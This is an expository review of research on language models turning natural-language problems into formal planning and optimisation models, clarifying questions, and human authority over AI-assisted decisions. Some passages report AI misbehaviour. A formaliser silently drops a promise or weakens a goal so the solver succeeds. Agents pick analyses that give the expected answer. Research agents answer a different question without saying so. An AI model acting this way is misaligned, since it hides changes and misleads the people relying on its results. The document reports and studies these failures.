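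Formalisers had improved a great deal by 2026. In *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026), the language model works more like a programmer. It can edit the files, check their syntax, run the planner and request a review of the plan, in any order. It is given a short description and the names of the actions, and must work out the preconditions and effects itself. With DeepSeek v4 Flash, it produced working plans for 95 of 106 problems (89.6%). The best adapted version of an earlier formaliser reached 45.3% with the same language model, and direct planning reached 74.5%. The freedom to choose the next step seems to have mattered, because the same tools in a fixed order solved only 60 problems. However, these results come from single runs, and the method depends heavily on the language model, since it solved none of the problems with Llama 4 Scout.

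Translating only the goal is easier. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) gave six language models informal goals written by video game testers. Each model translated more than 92% of the goals correctly. The remaining failures came from ambiguous wording and limits on what the domain model could express.

Language models seem to have more trouble writing optimisation models when the problem departs from a textbook case. *OPT-Engine* (2026) found that more complicated wording did little harm to accuracy, but adding even simple constraints reduced it substantially. This is probably because language models rely on familiar versions of well-known problems. The pattern is worrying because real problems usually have extra local rules.

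### Broken models, mistranslations and omissions

A formaliser's output can fail the person in three ways, and each calls for different checks.

| Error | In the truck problem | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Broken model: the solver can't run the file or finds no answer | The code refers to a number of trucks that it never defines | Syntax checks and explanations of infeasibility |
| Mistranslation: the file runs but misstates the description | The coordinator asks for 2,400 meals at each camp, and the file requires 2,400 in total | Back-translation and test cases, though neither catches every case |
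| Omission: the file matches the description, but the person left something out | The coordinator doesn't mention that North's store holds only 5,000 meals | Questions to the person, or someone who knows the store |

Broken models are the easiest to deal with. A syntax checker finds misspelt keywords, undeclared objects and facts with the wrong number of arguments, and usually reports the line where each error occurs. Running the planner exposes other faults, such as a missing starting fact that makes the goal unreachable. When PDDLCoder's planner finds the problem unsolvable, the formaliser gets a short report on how many facts and actions were reachable and whether the goal could be satisfied.

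Sometimes the solver finds no answer because the person's requirements can't all be met. Suppose the coordinator has promised at least 7,000 meals to North and 2,400 to South. That takes eleven trucks, seven for North and four for South, but there are only ten. A report of "infeasible" is little use to someone who has never seen an optimisation model. A good explanation identifies the smallest set of requirements that conflict, here the two promises and the size of the fleet. The coordinator then has to find another truck or break a promise.

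Letting the formaliser settle this by itself would be dangerous, because it could make the problem solvable by dropping South's promise without reporting it, which would replace an obvious error with a hidden one. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) warns that a solver can accept a file even though the formaliser has weakened the goal, omitted constraints or altered the actions.

### Files that run but misstate the problem

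Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, measured the gap between producing a problem file that runs and producing one that is correct. Language models wrote problem files for existing domain models. Each file had to pass a syntax check and a check against the domain file, lead to a valid plan, and pass a review by a second language model. Rosa and colleagues then compared it with a reference file.

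On several classical planning tasks, at least 93% of the files that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote were equivalent to the reference. On problems with durations and numerical quantities, 98% of GPT-5.5's files passed all the checks, but only 7% matched the reference. For Opus 4.7, the figures were 93% and 25%. The low match rates exaggerate the number of errors, because the comparison was strict and there can be several correct ways to write the same problem. Still, some of the mismatches were real faults, such as a missing optimisation target or incomplete starting quantities.

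The critic was supposed to catch such faults. Rosa and colleagues read 24 files from the main experiments, which used the small model GPT-4.1 mini, and agreed with the critic on only 13. It accepted three unfaithful files and rejected eight faithful ones. A stronger critic would probably do better.

A correct optimal value doesn't guarantee a correct model either. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OptArgus*, had experts examine thousands of optimisation models written by language models. For some language models, up to 31.1% of the outputs with the correct optimal value had structural errors. One kind of error is writing "at most two" instead of "exactly two". Another is omitting a constraint that doesn't affect the answer with the current data.

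For example, suppose the truck coordinator states that North's store holds 5,000 meals and that each camp needs at least 2,400, but the formaliser leaves out the minimum. The solver assigns five trucks to each camp, which is correct because South gets 3,000 meals anyway. Next month North builds a bigger store that holds 8,000 meals, and the coordinator updates that number. The model still lacks the minimum, so the solver assigns eight trucks to North and two to South, and South gets only 1,200 meals. With the minimum included, it would have assigned six to North and four to South.

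Back-translation is one way to find such errors. A language model turns the formal model back into ordinary words, and a person or program compares them with the original description. If the file requires 2,400 meals in total, a good back-translation will contain "in total", and the coordinator can object. *claimcheck* (2026) surveys systems, some of which ask users to accept or reject pieces of the translation, or examples that distinguish one reading from another.

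*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) automates the comparison. Its method translates the formal version back into words, formalises those words again and checks whether the two formal versions agree. A disagreement means that some step changed the meaning, but agreement doesn't show that the formal versions are correct. If the formaliser writes "in total" at the start and every later step preserves it, the two versions match and both are wrong. A person or program therefore still has to compare the words with the original description, so the paper discusses adding a check of whether one text follows from another.

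Back-translation can also raise false alarms, since the translation back may be faulty. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) cautions that back-translation doesn't always reliably show whether the original translation was right. In one comparison that *claimcheck* cites, on hand-labelled mathematical statements, back-translation scored 0.65 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, while the alternative scored 0.85.

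Test cases add information that isn't in the file. The person can supply plans that should work and plans that shouldn't, and a program checks that the formal model accepts the first kind and rejects the second. A coordinator who wants at least 2,400 meals at each camp could add "nine trucks North and one South" as a plan to reject. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) uses a richer version of this idea, giving the formaliser feedback from known problems, their plans and their landmarks, which are facts that must be true at some point in every successful plan.

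Reviewing the solver's plan against the description can help too. In PDDLCoder, a language model does this without seeing the PDDL, so that mistakes in the file don't mislead it. In one domain, a robot arm moves rings between pegs, and the formaliser often left out the rule that a ring can't move while another ring is on top of it. The reviewer could spot this error in the plan. Removing the reviewer raised the number of unusable plans from 9 to 28 out of 106.

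### What the person left out

None of these checks is much help if the formal model matches the description perfectly and the description is incomplete. Here are three versions of the truck problem:

| What the coordinator states | Trucks North | Trucks South | Meals delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver the most meals | 10 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Also, each camp needs at least 2,400 meals | 6 | 4 | 8,400 |
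| Also, North's store holds at most 5,000 meals | 5 | 5 | 8,000 |

Each answer is optimal for the problem as stated. The number of meals falls as the coordinator adds requirements, so the least complete description seems to give the best result. But if the coordinator forgets a real storage limit, the six-and-four plan sends 6,000 meals to a store with room for 5,000. Only 7,400 meals can then be stored, 600 fewer than under the five-and-five plan.

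A program that reads only the text can't reliably find the missing limit. Suppose two coordinators type the same message, but one has a store that holds 5,000 meals and the other has plenty of room. The program has to treat both messages the same way. If it accepts them, it misses the first coordinator's limit, and if it rejects them, it raises a false alarm for the second. A more capable program would have the same problem, because the text doesn't contain the difference.

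What a program can do is notice that the text leaves something open. Ge, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Before You Optimize*, give an exact definition of a complete description. Let $\mathcal{B}(P)$ be the set of plausible ways to fill in what a description $P$ leaves open, and let $\phi(P,c)$ be the structure of the formal model that results from filling it in with $c$. The description is complete if

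$$|\{\phi(P,c) : c \in \mathcal{B}(P)\}| = 1,$$

which means that every plausible way of filling it in leads to the same structure. "Deliver the most meals" is incomplete by this definition, since it is plausible that a camp has a storage limit and plausible that it doesn't. But someone has to judge what counts as plausible.

A language model can fill some gaps in a description from its knowledge of standard problems. *Opt-Verifier* (2026) describes a model that at first left out a basic rule of a network problem, that whatever flows into a junction must flow out again. When prompted to identify the type of problem, it recognised a maximum-flow problem and added the rule. This works because the rule holds in every problem of that type. It would not supply the capacity of North's store, which is specific to one building.

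Language models don't always flag missing information. While cleaning up test problems, *OptiMind* (2025) found one about assigning aircraft to routes that listed two costs followed by "and so on". OpenAI's o-series models filled such gaps with reasonable made-up values. These were useful for repairing a benchmark, but an airline would want the real costs.

Asking the user is safer than guessing. In *SAILOR*, Sadeghi, Smith and Del Rey Fernández (2026) removed important numbers from 1,723 optimisation problems and had a system identify its own guesses and ask about them. The system reached the correct optimal value in 5.6% to 34.2% of cases without questions, depending on the dataset, and in 27.0% to 87.6% with them. It needed an average of only 1.4 to 5.7 questions per problem. However, the test was generous because a simulated user always gave the exact value, and the descriptions marked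 the gaps with phrases like "some quantity", which the coordinator's message does not do.

Ge and colleagues set a harder test by removing whole requirements. They took 100 complete optimisation problems and hid 178 facts about objectives, constraints and assumptions, such as whether a courier has to return to the starting point. The language models could question a simulated user until they signalled that they were ready to write the formal model. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, but it uncovered all the important missing facts in only 58.3% of runs. GPT-5.5 did so in 44.9% of runs when it had to ask multiple-choice questions.

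The language models often stopped too soon, after two to four questions on average. They also made unstated assumptions, such as treating the courier's route as a round trip without asking. Ge and colleagues improved the results by having the language model keep a list of unresolved gaps. With multiple-choice questions, this raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score from 50.6% to 67.5%, but the average number of questions rose from about two to about ten. Newer models may well ask better questions, but the simulated users knew every answer, and a real coordinator may not know how much North's store can hold.

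Some conflicts in a problem description call for a decision more than for further information. *OptiMind* also mentions a problem whose goal was to minimise costs and maximise the area covered. These goals usually conflict, and a solver can't balance them until somebody decides how much a larger area is worth.

Writing a formal model from a single description works best when the person can already describe the problem in nearly mathematical terms. *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026) gives the example of a school principal who states objectives, weights and constraints, but notes that other people usually describe their needs very differently. They may find it easier to react to a proposed plan than to list every requirement up front. Almost any coordinator who sees all ten trucks going North will remember that South needs food. But a plan that sends six trucks North and four South will look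 sensible to a coordinator who doesn't know the size of the store.

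## What the human expert has to specify

Some parts of a specification need *knowledge* from people, such as the size of the store in the truck problem or which patients have no mobile phone, and a language model can often get this by asking. Other parts need *authority*, such as the authority to decide that some patients will wait longer so that a clinic can see more people. That decision would belong to the clinic even if a model could predict it correctly every time.

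Suppose the manager of a doctors' clinic wants fewer missed appointments and asks a language model for help. The work might divide like this:

| Part | What the model can draft | What it can learn by asking | What a person has to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Fewer empty slots, shorter waits, fair access | Which of these the manager had in mind | How much waiting is acceptable for one more filled slot |
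| Constraints | Privacy law, usual opening hours | The nurse works only on Wednesdays | Whether the clinic may book two patients into one slot |
| Starting facts | Typical rates of missed appointments | 300 patients have only a landline | Whether the records are accurate |
| Actions | Text messages, phone calls, double booking | Reception has a free hour each morning | Whether to spend that hour on phone calls |
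| Test of success | A comparison of missed appointments before and after | The clinic moved to a new building in March | How big a fall would justify the cost |

The division changes as models improve. A model with access to the clinic's phone list could count the landlines without anyone's help. The last column should shrink more slowly, because it mostly contains decisions that somebody has to be responsible for.

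### Trade-offs between goals

Suppose double booking would fill 40 more slots a month but make 60 patients wait over an hour. Text reminders would fill 25 more slots and keep nobody waiting. If $w$ is the harm of one long wait, measured in filled slots, double booking is the better plan only if

$$40 - 60w > 25,$$

which means that $w$ has to be less than a quarter. In other words, one extra appointment has to be worth more than four long waits.

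A language model can do this arithmetic, which helps because a question about four people waiting an hour is much easier to answer than one about how much the clinic values its patients' time. The model could also guess the answer from what other clinics do, but the manager has to justify the choice if patients complain, and may know that most of the people waiting would be parents with small children.

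Many people seem to want this arrangement. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of how people want to use AI agents, found a recurring preference for letting AI do large parts of a task while people keep authority over the consequential decisions. The study separates how much of the work AI does from how much AI directs it, so someone can hand over nearly all the labour and still insist on approving the result. However, this preference is not evidence that the arrangement produces better results.

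### Unwritten constraints and local facts

Even a precise number can leave a constraint ambiguous. In an example from Ge and colleagues, a factory's 15,000 available production hours are clearly a limit, but demand for 1,000 units doesn't establish whether the factory has to deliver them all on time or may deliver some late. A language model can flag both readings for the expert to choose between. The answer may be in a contract, or it may depend on which customers will accept a delay.

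Sadeghi and colleagues assume that users can supply a missing number when the system asks a concrete question, even if they didn't know to mention it. That is reasonable for the number of landlines, which somebody can look up, but it works less well for skills that people have never put into words. *How to Build AI Agents by Augmenting LLMs with Codified Human Expert* (2026) describes engineers who interviewed a specialist in scientific charts and needed two methods to capture the expert's rules. They wrote some rules as code and put others, which depended on context and judgement, into the language model's instructions as guidelines.

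Much of a doctor's job is establishing the starting facts. Patients arrive with a complaint, and the doctor turns it into a case by asking about symptoms, medicines and past illnesses. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the one they finally accepted. The paper calls the distance between a complaint and a clearly stated case the "preformulation gap". It objects that tests of medical language models often start with the stated case, so a high score is little evidence that the model could have obtained the facts.

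### The quantity to be estimated

In data analysis, the objective has to include the *estimand*, the exact quantity the analysis is supposed to estimate. Two analysts can do faultless calculations on the same data and disagree because they estimated different quantities.

Suppose a chemical damages some people's throats, and the damage leads to extra check-ups and sometimes to cancer:

| | Exposed people | Cancers among them | Unexposed people | Cancers among them |
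|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra check-ups | 400 | 28 | 100 | 7 |
| No extra check-ups | 600 | 12 | 900 | 18 |
| Total | 1,000 | 40 | 1,000 | 25 |

The chemical raises the number of cancers per thousand people from 25 to 40. But an analyst who compares only people with the same pattern of check-ups will find no effect, because the cancer rate is 7% among people with extra check-ups and 2% among people without them, with or without exposure to the chemical. Adjusting for check-ups removes from the comparison the damage through which the chemical causes cancer, so the totals are the right figures to use for deciding whether it causes cancer.

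Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, gave four AI agents a task containing this trap. The agents received 20,000 invented health records and had to determine whether an exposure caused throat cancer. In these records, the exposure nearly doubled the odds of cancer (an odds ratio of about 1.8 to 1.9). Adjusting for follow-up visits and medicine use, both recorded after the exposure, made the effect look smaller. Yang used the same numbers in every version of the task but varied the name of the exposure, calling it alcohol, "exposure X" or COVID-19 vaccination.

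Three of the four agents consistently concluded that alcohol caused the cancer but mostly did not conclude that vaccination did. Claude Opus 4.8 chose an analysis that adjusted for the later variables in 66% of the vaccination runs but only 6% of the alcohol runs. The fourth agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave the same yes-or-no answer whatever the exposure was called.

Yang then tested whether a better specification would help, using only the agent GLM-5.2:

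| Instructions | Found harm from vaccination | Found harm from alcohol |
|---|---|---|
| Original task | 12% | 100% |
| Also named the total causal effect as the estimand | 28% | 100% |
| Also stressed that visits and medicine use came after exposure | 46% | 100% |

Naming the estimand narrowed the gap from 88 to 72 percentage points, and stressing the timing narrowed it to 54. Both were worth doing, but the agent still treated the two labels very differently.

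Some of the remaining gap could be sensible, because an analyst who knows of good evidence that vaccines don't cause throat cancer should be slower to accept one surprising dataset. But Yang also built a version in which the exposure was harmless and adjusting for the later variables produced a false sign of harm. GLM-5.2 then chose the bad adjustment in 20% of the alcohol runs and none of the vaccination runs. It seems to have chosen methods partly by whether they gave the expected answer. Someone who wants to know what a particular dataset shows may therefore also need to state whether the analyst should use outside knowledge. Yang's two variants didn't include that instruction.

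### Actions and what counts as done

Language models probably need the least help with the list of actions, especially in software, where they often know more commands than the user. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measured who decides what in about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, a tool in which Claude edits files and runs programs. The sessions involved about 235,000 people and took place between October 2025 and April 2026.

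A language model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions included what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done. Execution decisions included which files to change and which commands to run. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. These figures don't measure how many of those decisions people needed to make, since Claude might have planned some of the sessions just as well if the users had let it.

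The sessions' outcomes are better evidence that users' knowledge matters. The language model also rated each user's expertise at the task, from novice to expert. Novices' sessions reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher, so most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate. Novices gave up without any code written in 19% of the sessions that ran into trouble, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

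Expertise meant knowledge of the task's subject. In Anthropic's example, an accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they can state exactly which rules a script has to enforce and notice when it mishandles an unusual case at the end of the month. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. Experts also delegated more work, and each of their messages led to about 12 actions by Claude, compared with five for a message from a novice.

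The study's weakness is that a language model rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts. It judged expertise by how precisely users gave directions, what they asked Claude to check, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. It counted success as verified only if it judged that the session had succeeded and found hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved code or the user's confirmation. Someone who asks for tests will therefore tend to look more expert and leave more evidence of success, even if the program is no better. Anthropic compared sessions that were similar in type of work, value, subject and date, which rules out some other explanations but not this one. It also couldn't see whether anyone used the code afterwards.

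### Who keeps control when the stakes are high

In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, a Stanford group (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 249,834 ordinary conversations held on Claude's consumer website during two weeks in April and May 2026. Anthropic (2026), which supplied the data and released the first findings in August, could review the work for privacy and accuracy but had no say over the conclusions. The researchers wrote questions about the conversations, Claude answered them for each one, and the researchers saw only the totals.

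Of the conversations that involved an assessable task, 56% were "consequential" or "high-stakes", meaning that mistakes would affect other people, be hard to undo or do serious damage. People led the work with the AI assisting in 72% of conversations, and the AI did most or all of the work in 18%. That second share was 59% for making presentation slides and 5% for personal medical guidance.

People who lead the work don't necessarily check it carefully. The share of users who mainly reworked Claude's output rose from 46% for trivial tasks to 60% for consequential ones, then fell to 52% for high-stakes ones. Between consequential and high-stakes tasks, the share who mainly asked for explanations rose from 11% to 21%. Shao and colleagues describe this shift as close scrutiny in one part of the paper and as a possible weakening of oversight in another. The percentages fit both readings, because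 someone with a contract to sign may sensibly want to understand it before changing anything, or may be deferring to a document they don't feel able to criticise.

People also specified high-stakes tasks only a little more precisely than trivial ones. Their language scored 21% higher on the researchers' measure of specificity, although the conversations were nearly twice as long. This could mean that people work out the specification as they go, which is fine if the model raises the right points.

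The labels are rough. For each question, the researchers compared Claude's answers with their own on ten public conversations and adjusted the wording until all ten matched. Ten is a small sample for categories this vague. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that a model required to answer a question about every conversation will find an answer even without evidence. It might conclude that someone dislikes running because they asked for book recommendations.

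Almost half the conversations contained "friction", meaning anything that slowed the user down. In 42% of those, the user's request was vague and the model misread it. Vague requests alone caused the friction in another 19%. Users often recovered by challenging the model's reasoning, which led to a productive outcome 82% of the time, or by correcting a factual error, which did so 77% of the time. Rewording the same request worked less well.

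### Questions worth asking

If so much of the trouble starts with vague requests, an obvious remedy is for the model to ask more questions. But questions take time to answer, and many of them are useless. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, use a standard idea from decision theory to define the value of a question $a$:

$$V(a) = \mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[\max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid o]\Big] - \max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y)].$$

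Here $o$ is the user's answer, $y$ is what the assistant might produce, $U(y)$ is how good that would be for the user, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the possibilities. The value of asking is the highest average $U(y)$ the assistant can achieve with the answer, minus the highest it can achieve without asking.

To adapt their example, suppose someone asks for a picture of a family at breakfast. The assistant thinks it equally likely that the picture is for a furniture advert or a cereal advert. A picture that shows off the table is worth 10 to the furniture company and 2 to the cereal company, and one that shows off the cereal is worth 2 to the furniture company and 10 to the cereal company. If the assistant doesn't ask, it can expect at most $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 2 = 6$. If it asks what the picture is for, it can always get 10, so the question is worth 4. A question about the colour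 of the curtains is worth nothing if neither company cares.

Predicting which details matter to the user is difficult. M R and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to do this. They took long descriptions of photographs, hid up to 15 details and had another model turn the rest into an ordinary request. Qwen3-8B then questioned a simulated user who knew every detail but answered only the questions it was asked. Qwen3-8B was rewarded according to the share of hidden details that appeared in its final description. Training raised that share from 28% to 78%. Without asking questions, the trained and untrained versions both recovered about 14%, so the training improved the questions rather than the guesses.

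The researchers then ran a preregistered experiment with 76 people, who completed 456 rounds. In each round, the participant saw a photograph, wrote a request for a matching picture and answered questions for as long as they liked. With the trained model, participants answered an average of 2.8 questions instead of 4.9, finished about a minute and a half sooner and got closer matches. But the questions were longer, and participants read and wrote slightly more in total.

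Participants could look at the photograph the whole time and still left out details that better questions brought out. That suggests people's first descriptions will often be incomplete even when they know exactly what they want. But the photograph made the task easier than much real work. The clinic's manager has no picture of the ideal appointment system and may not have decided how long patients can reasonably wait. In that case, a question can make the manager think about it but can't bring out an answer that doesn't exist yet.

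In software, too, choosing questions well matters more than asking many. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model to ask about details that affect the result and that a user could plausibly know. The model matched GPT-5's success rate while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. Further questions often failed to improve the results or made them worse. In health, *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) tested an assistant that asked clarifying questions in 88% of its first replies, compared with 8% for an ordinary one. People who tried both with their own health questions found the assistant that asked more questions more helpful and better suited to their situation. Those ratings measured satisfaction, not whether the advice was right.

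Language models seem to be good at asking the standard questions. *ELICITED* (2026) had models interview simulated patients to decide how urgently each needed care, and most covered similar high-priority topics early on. This is useful, and is to be expected from systems trained on a lot of medical writing.

Models' tendency to stop too soon has proved harder to fix. In the open-ended version of Ge and colleagues' test, even the improved method stopped too soon in 41% of runs. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) found a related problem in research agents. Given a vague query, they may answer a broader or different question, with good citations, and usually don't mention that anything was missing.

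### Learning from what experts do

Experts often can't explain what they know. As the philosopher Michael Polanyi put it, "we can know more than we can tell." A model might be able to learn this knowledge by studying what experts do, so experts may not always be needed to write specifications.

Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tried this with maths tutoring in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*. They gave GPT-4o a set of 320 short conversations, each ending with a schoolchild's mistake, along with a novice tutor's reply and an expert's reply to each. GPT-4o then wrote guidance on how experts respond. The researchers compared this guidance with a three-step method that an earlier team had drawn from interviews with four expert tutors.

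In each group, about 90 novices read one set of guidance or none, then replied to five mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10. Guidance that GPT-4o wrote after seeing the conversations narrowed the gap between novices and experts by half a point more than the experts' method did. Guidance it wrote without seeing them was no better than the experts' method, so the advantage came from the records of what experts had done.

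This is real evidence against the view that experts have to put their knowledge into words, but it has limits besides GPT-4o scoring the replies. Most of the gain was in how caring the replies seemed, and the difference in usefulness was not significant. The method also needs several hundred examples that somebody has to recognise as good work. And before the scoring began, the researchers shaped the test of success by changing the definition of "useful" to favour replies that helped pupils find their own mistakes over replies that gave the answer.

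*The Digital Apprentice* (2026) raises the more general problem that many different accounts of an expert's method can fit the same observations. Suppose the clinic's receptionist always gives one patient the first appointment of the day. The patient may get anxious in a crowded waiting room, or may have a bus to catch at ten. A model can copy the habit successfully without the true explanation as long as new cases resemble the old ones. When they don't, for example because the bus timetable has changed, it would do better to ask the receptionist.

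### When people describe the problem badly

Leaving part of a specification to a person helps only if that person can supply it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 people in the UK and gave each written medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache. Participants had to choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they thought relevant. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet searches.

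Given the full scenario, the language models identified at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the models did so less than 34.5% of the time, which was worse than the control group. These people were no better or worse than the control group at choosing a course of action.

The transcripts make it possible to estimate where the correct answers were lost:

| Stage | At least one relevant condition |
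|---|---|
| Model given the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Model's suggestions during the conversation | About 69% on average |
| Participant's final answer | Below 34.5% |

About 26 percentage points of the loss came from conversations in which no relevant condition was mentioned. At least another 34 came from participants who left a relevant condition out of their final answer even though it had been mentioned. So a little under half of the loss happened while people were describing the problem, and a little over half while they were using the reply.

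Incomplete descriptions explain only part of the first loss. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 of the opening messages left out important information, though seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly advised to seek emergency care and the other was advised to lie down in a dark room.

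The second loss isn't simply a matter of careless reading either, because the replies evidently didn't help participants much in telling good suggestions from bad. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 39% were correct, so they chose among the suggestions only slightly better than chance.

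The models' 94.9% result in the trial depended on scenarios that three doctors had drafted and revised until they agreed on the right course of action. Experts had already specified the problem, and the models still chose the right course of action only 56.3% of the time. This weakens the argument, sometimes based on the trial, for letting the model decide alone.

These models date from 2024, and current ones may ask better questions and explain their answers more clearly. But newer products are not necessarily safe on their own. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than was needed in 51.6% of clear emergencies. That study used written cases, so patients' poor descriptions are unlikely to explain the errors.

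Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with simulated patients, who identified a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. The simulated patients' results on a scenario did not predict real people's results on it. This is a reason for caution about the experiments on clarifying questions that used only simulated users, and it makes M R and colleagues' test with real people more valuable.

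In investing, the person's own contributions appear to be what hurt performance. Swedroe's *AI Meets DIY* summarises a May 2026 study by Moss, Wegner and Zechman of an investment adviser built on ChatGPT models. The study covered 3,141 conversations and 4,535 recommended portfolios from February to June 2024. The researchers measured performance with the Sharpe ratio, which divides an investment's return above a safe rate by how much its returns fluctuate.

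Each additional message from an investor was associated with a 2.1% lower Sharpe ratio over the following two quarters, and naming a particular share with a 9.5% lower one. The portfolios were riskier, though they didn't earn less, because investors steered the tool towards recent winners and a smaller number of companies. In longer conversations, the last portfolio consistently did worse than the first. The portfolios people bought also did worse than the ones they ignored. Financially sophisticated investors did no harm by naming shares, but their extra messages were associated with as large a drop in the Sharpe ratio as anyone else's.

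The study was observational, so people who wanted risky portfolios may simply have written more messages. Some may also have had good reasons for taking more risk. Someone whose savings are mostly in a broad fund might want a small bet on one company, and the adviser's data might include only the bet. But taking more risk for no extra return is hard to justify as a habit, and the finding supports letting the tool choose the shares. The investor would still have to specify when they need the money and how large a loss they could bear, because market data doesn't include either.

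## Accuracy of people with and without AI assistance

The investors got worse results the more they told their adviser, whereas people who knew their subject got better results from Claude Code. Researchers can find out which pattern is more typical with a *meta-analysis*, which averages the results of many experiments and looks for reasons they differ. Vaccaro and colleagues produced a self-updating meta-analysis for generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Its October 2026 run covered 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers.

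Overall, people with AI performed better than people alone (augmentation, $g = 0.53$). In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI performed worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better ($g = -0.35$), so there was no synergy.

### What the two averages measure

An effect size is a measure of how far apart two groups' results are. The one used here, Hedges' $g$, gives the gap in standard deviations. A standard deviation describes how widely individual scores spread around their average, so $g$ can compare experiments that used different scales. If people with AI score $M_1$ on average, the comparison group scores $M_2$, the standard deviation is $s$ and there are $N$ participants altogether, then

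$$g = \left(1 - \frac{3}{4N - 9}\right)\frac{M_1 - M_2}{s}.$$

The bracket corrects for a tendency of small samples to exaggerate the gap. With 50 participants it equals 0.98, so it hardly matters.

Suppose people working alone score 60 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. A $g$ of 0.53 means people with AI score about 65 on average. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI does better than about 70% of the people without it.

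The average combines accuracy with speed and creative quality. It counts half a standard deviation of extra speed the same as half a standard deviation of extra accuracy, though a hospital would not consider them equivalent.

The two figures can't be added to show that AI alone beats people alone by 0.88, because the first comes from 451 experiments and the second from only 54, which may be unusual. The second comparison is also slightly biased against people using AI, because its baseline in each experiment is the higher of the person's and the AI's scores, and the higher score is often partly due to luck. This bias matters most when the two scores are close, and it probably explains only part of the shortfall.

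The results varied widely between experiments. An estimated 92.9% of the variation in the first comparison, and 93.8% in the second, was beyond what chance would produce (the $I^2$ statistic). The average gain of 0.53 is therefore a poor guide to what will happen at a particular law firm or clinic. Leaving out the most unusual experiments reduced the gain to 0.45 and the shortfall to 0.20.

Smaller experiments tended to report larger gains from AI. That can happen when small experiments with disappointing results go unpublished, although a standard method for estimating how many studies are missing found none. Vaccaro and colleagues also included only peer-reviewed papers in English. Peer review takes time, so many of the experiments must have used models well behind current ones.

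### AI agents as the reviewers

AI agents did nearly all the work of the 2026 analysis. They screened the titles and abstracts of 15,495 records, kept 2,403, tried to read those in full, and included 420. They then extracted the averages, standard deviations and numbers of participants.

Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they call a sanity check. They also had an agent built on a different company's model re-examine 30 papers at each stage. The agent agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions after full reading, and it found no incorrect numbers in the extracted data. But 30 papers is a small sample, so even if none of them contains an error, nearly one in ten of all the papers could.

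The best reason to trust the overall pattern is that the same researchers had already found it using conventional methods. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. The two collections of studies hardly overlap.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
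| Effect sizes | 370 | 1,955 |
| People with AI compared with people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| People with AI compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 (171 effect sizes) |
| $I^2$ for the second comparison | 97.7% | 93.8% |

The shortfall looks larger in 2026, but the margins of error overlap a good deal (−0.39 to −0.07 in 2024 and −0.52 to −0.18 in 2026), so synergy hasn't clearly become rarer.

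### Which tasks and arrangements did better

In the 2024 analysis, the result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When the AI did better, people with AI scored 0.54 lower than the AI alone. When people did better, people with AI scored 0.46 higher than people alone. People also did better than the AI in the bird-identification task, and there too the combination outperformed both.

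In the 2026 data, people with AI beat people alone by a wide margin when the AI was stronger, but not when the people were stronger. Synergy means beating whichever of the two is better alone, which is the person in the second case. The earlier gain of 0.46 for that case may therefore not carry over to generative AI.

Results also depended on the kind of task. In the 2024 results, combinations of people and AI fell short by 0.27 on *decision tasks*, where people choose among fixed options, but gained 0.19 on *creation tasks*, where they produce something open-ended such as a text or a picture. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), the university's announcement of the results, reported that combinations in creative work were often better than either partner alone. The evidence for that was thin, since it came from 34 effect sizes and the margin of error ran from −0.09 to 0.48, so the true average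 could be zero. The difference between the two kinds of task was still statistically significant.

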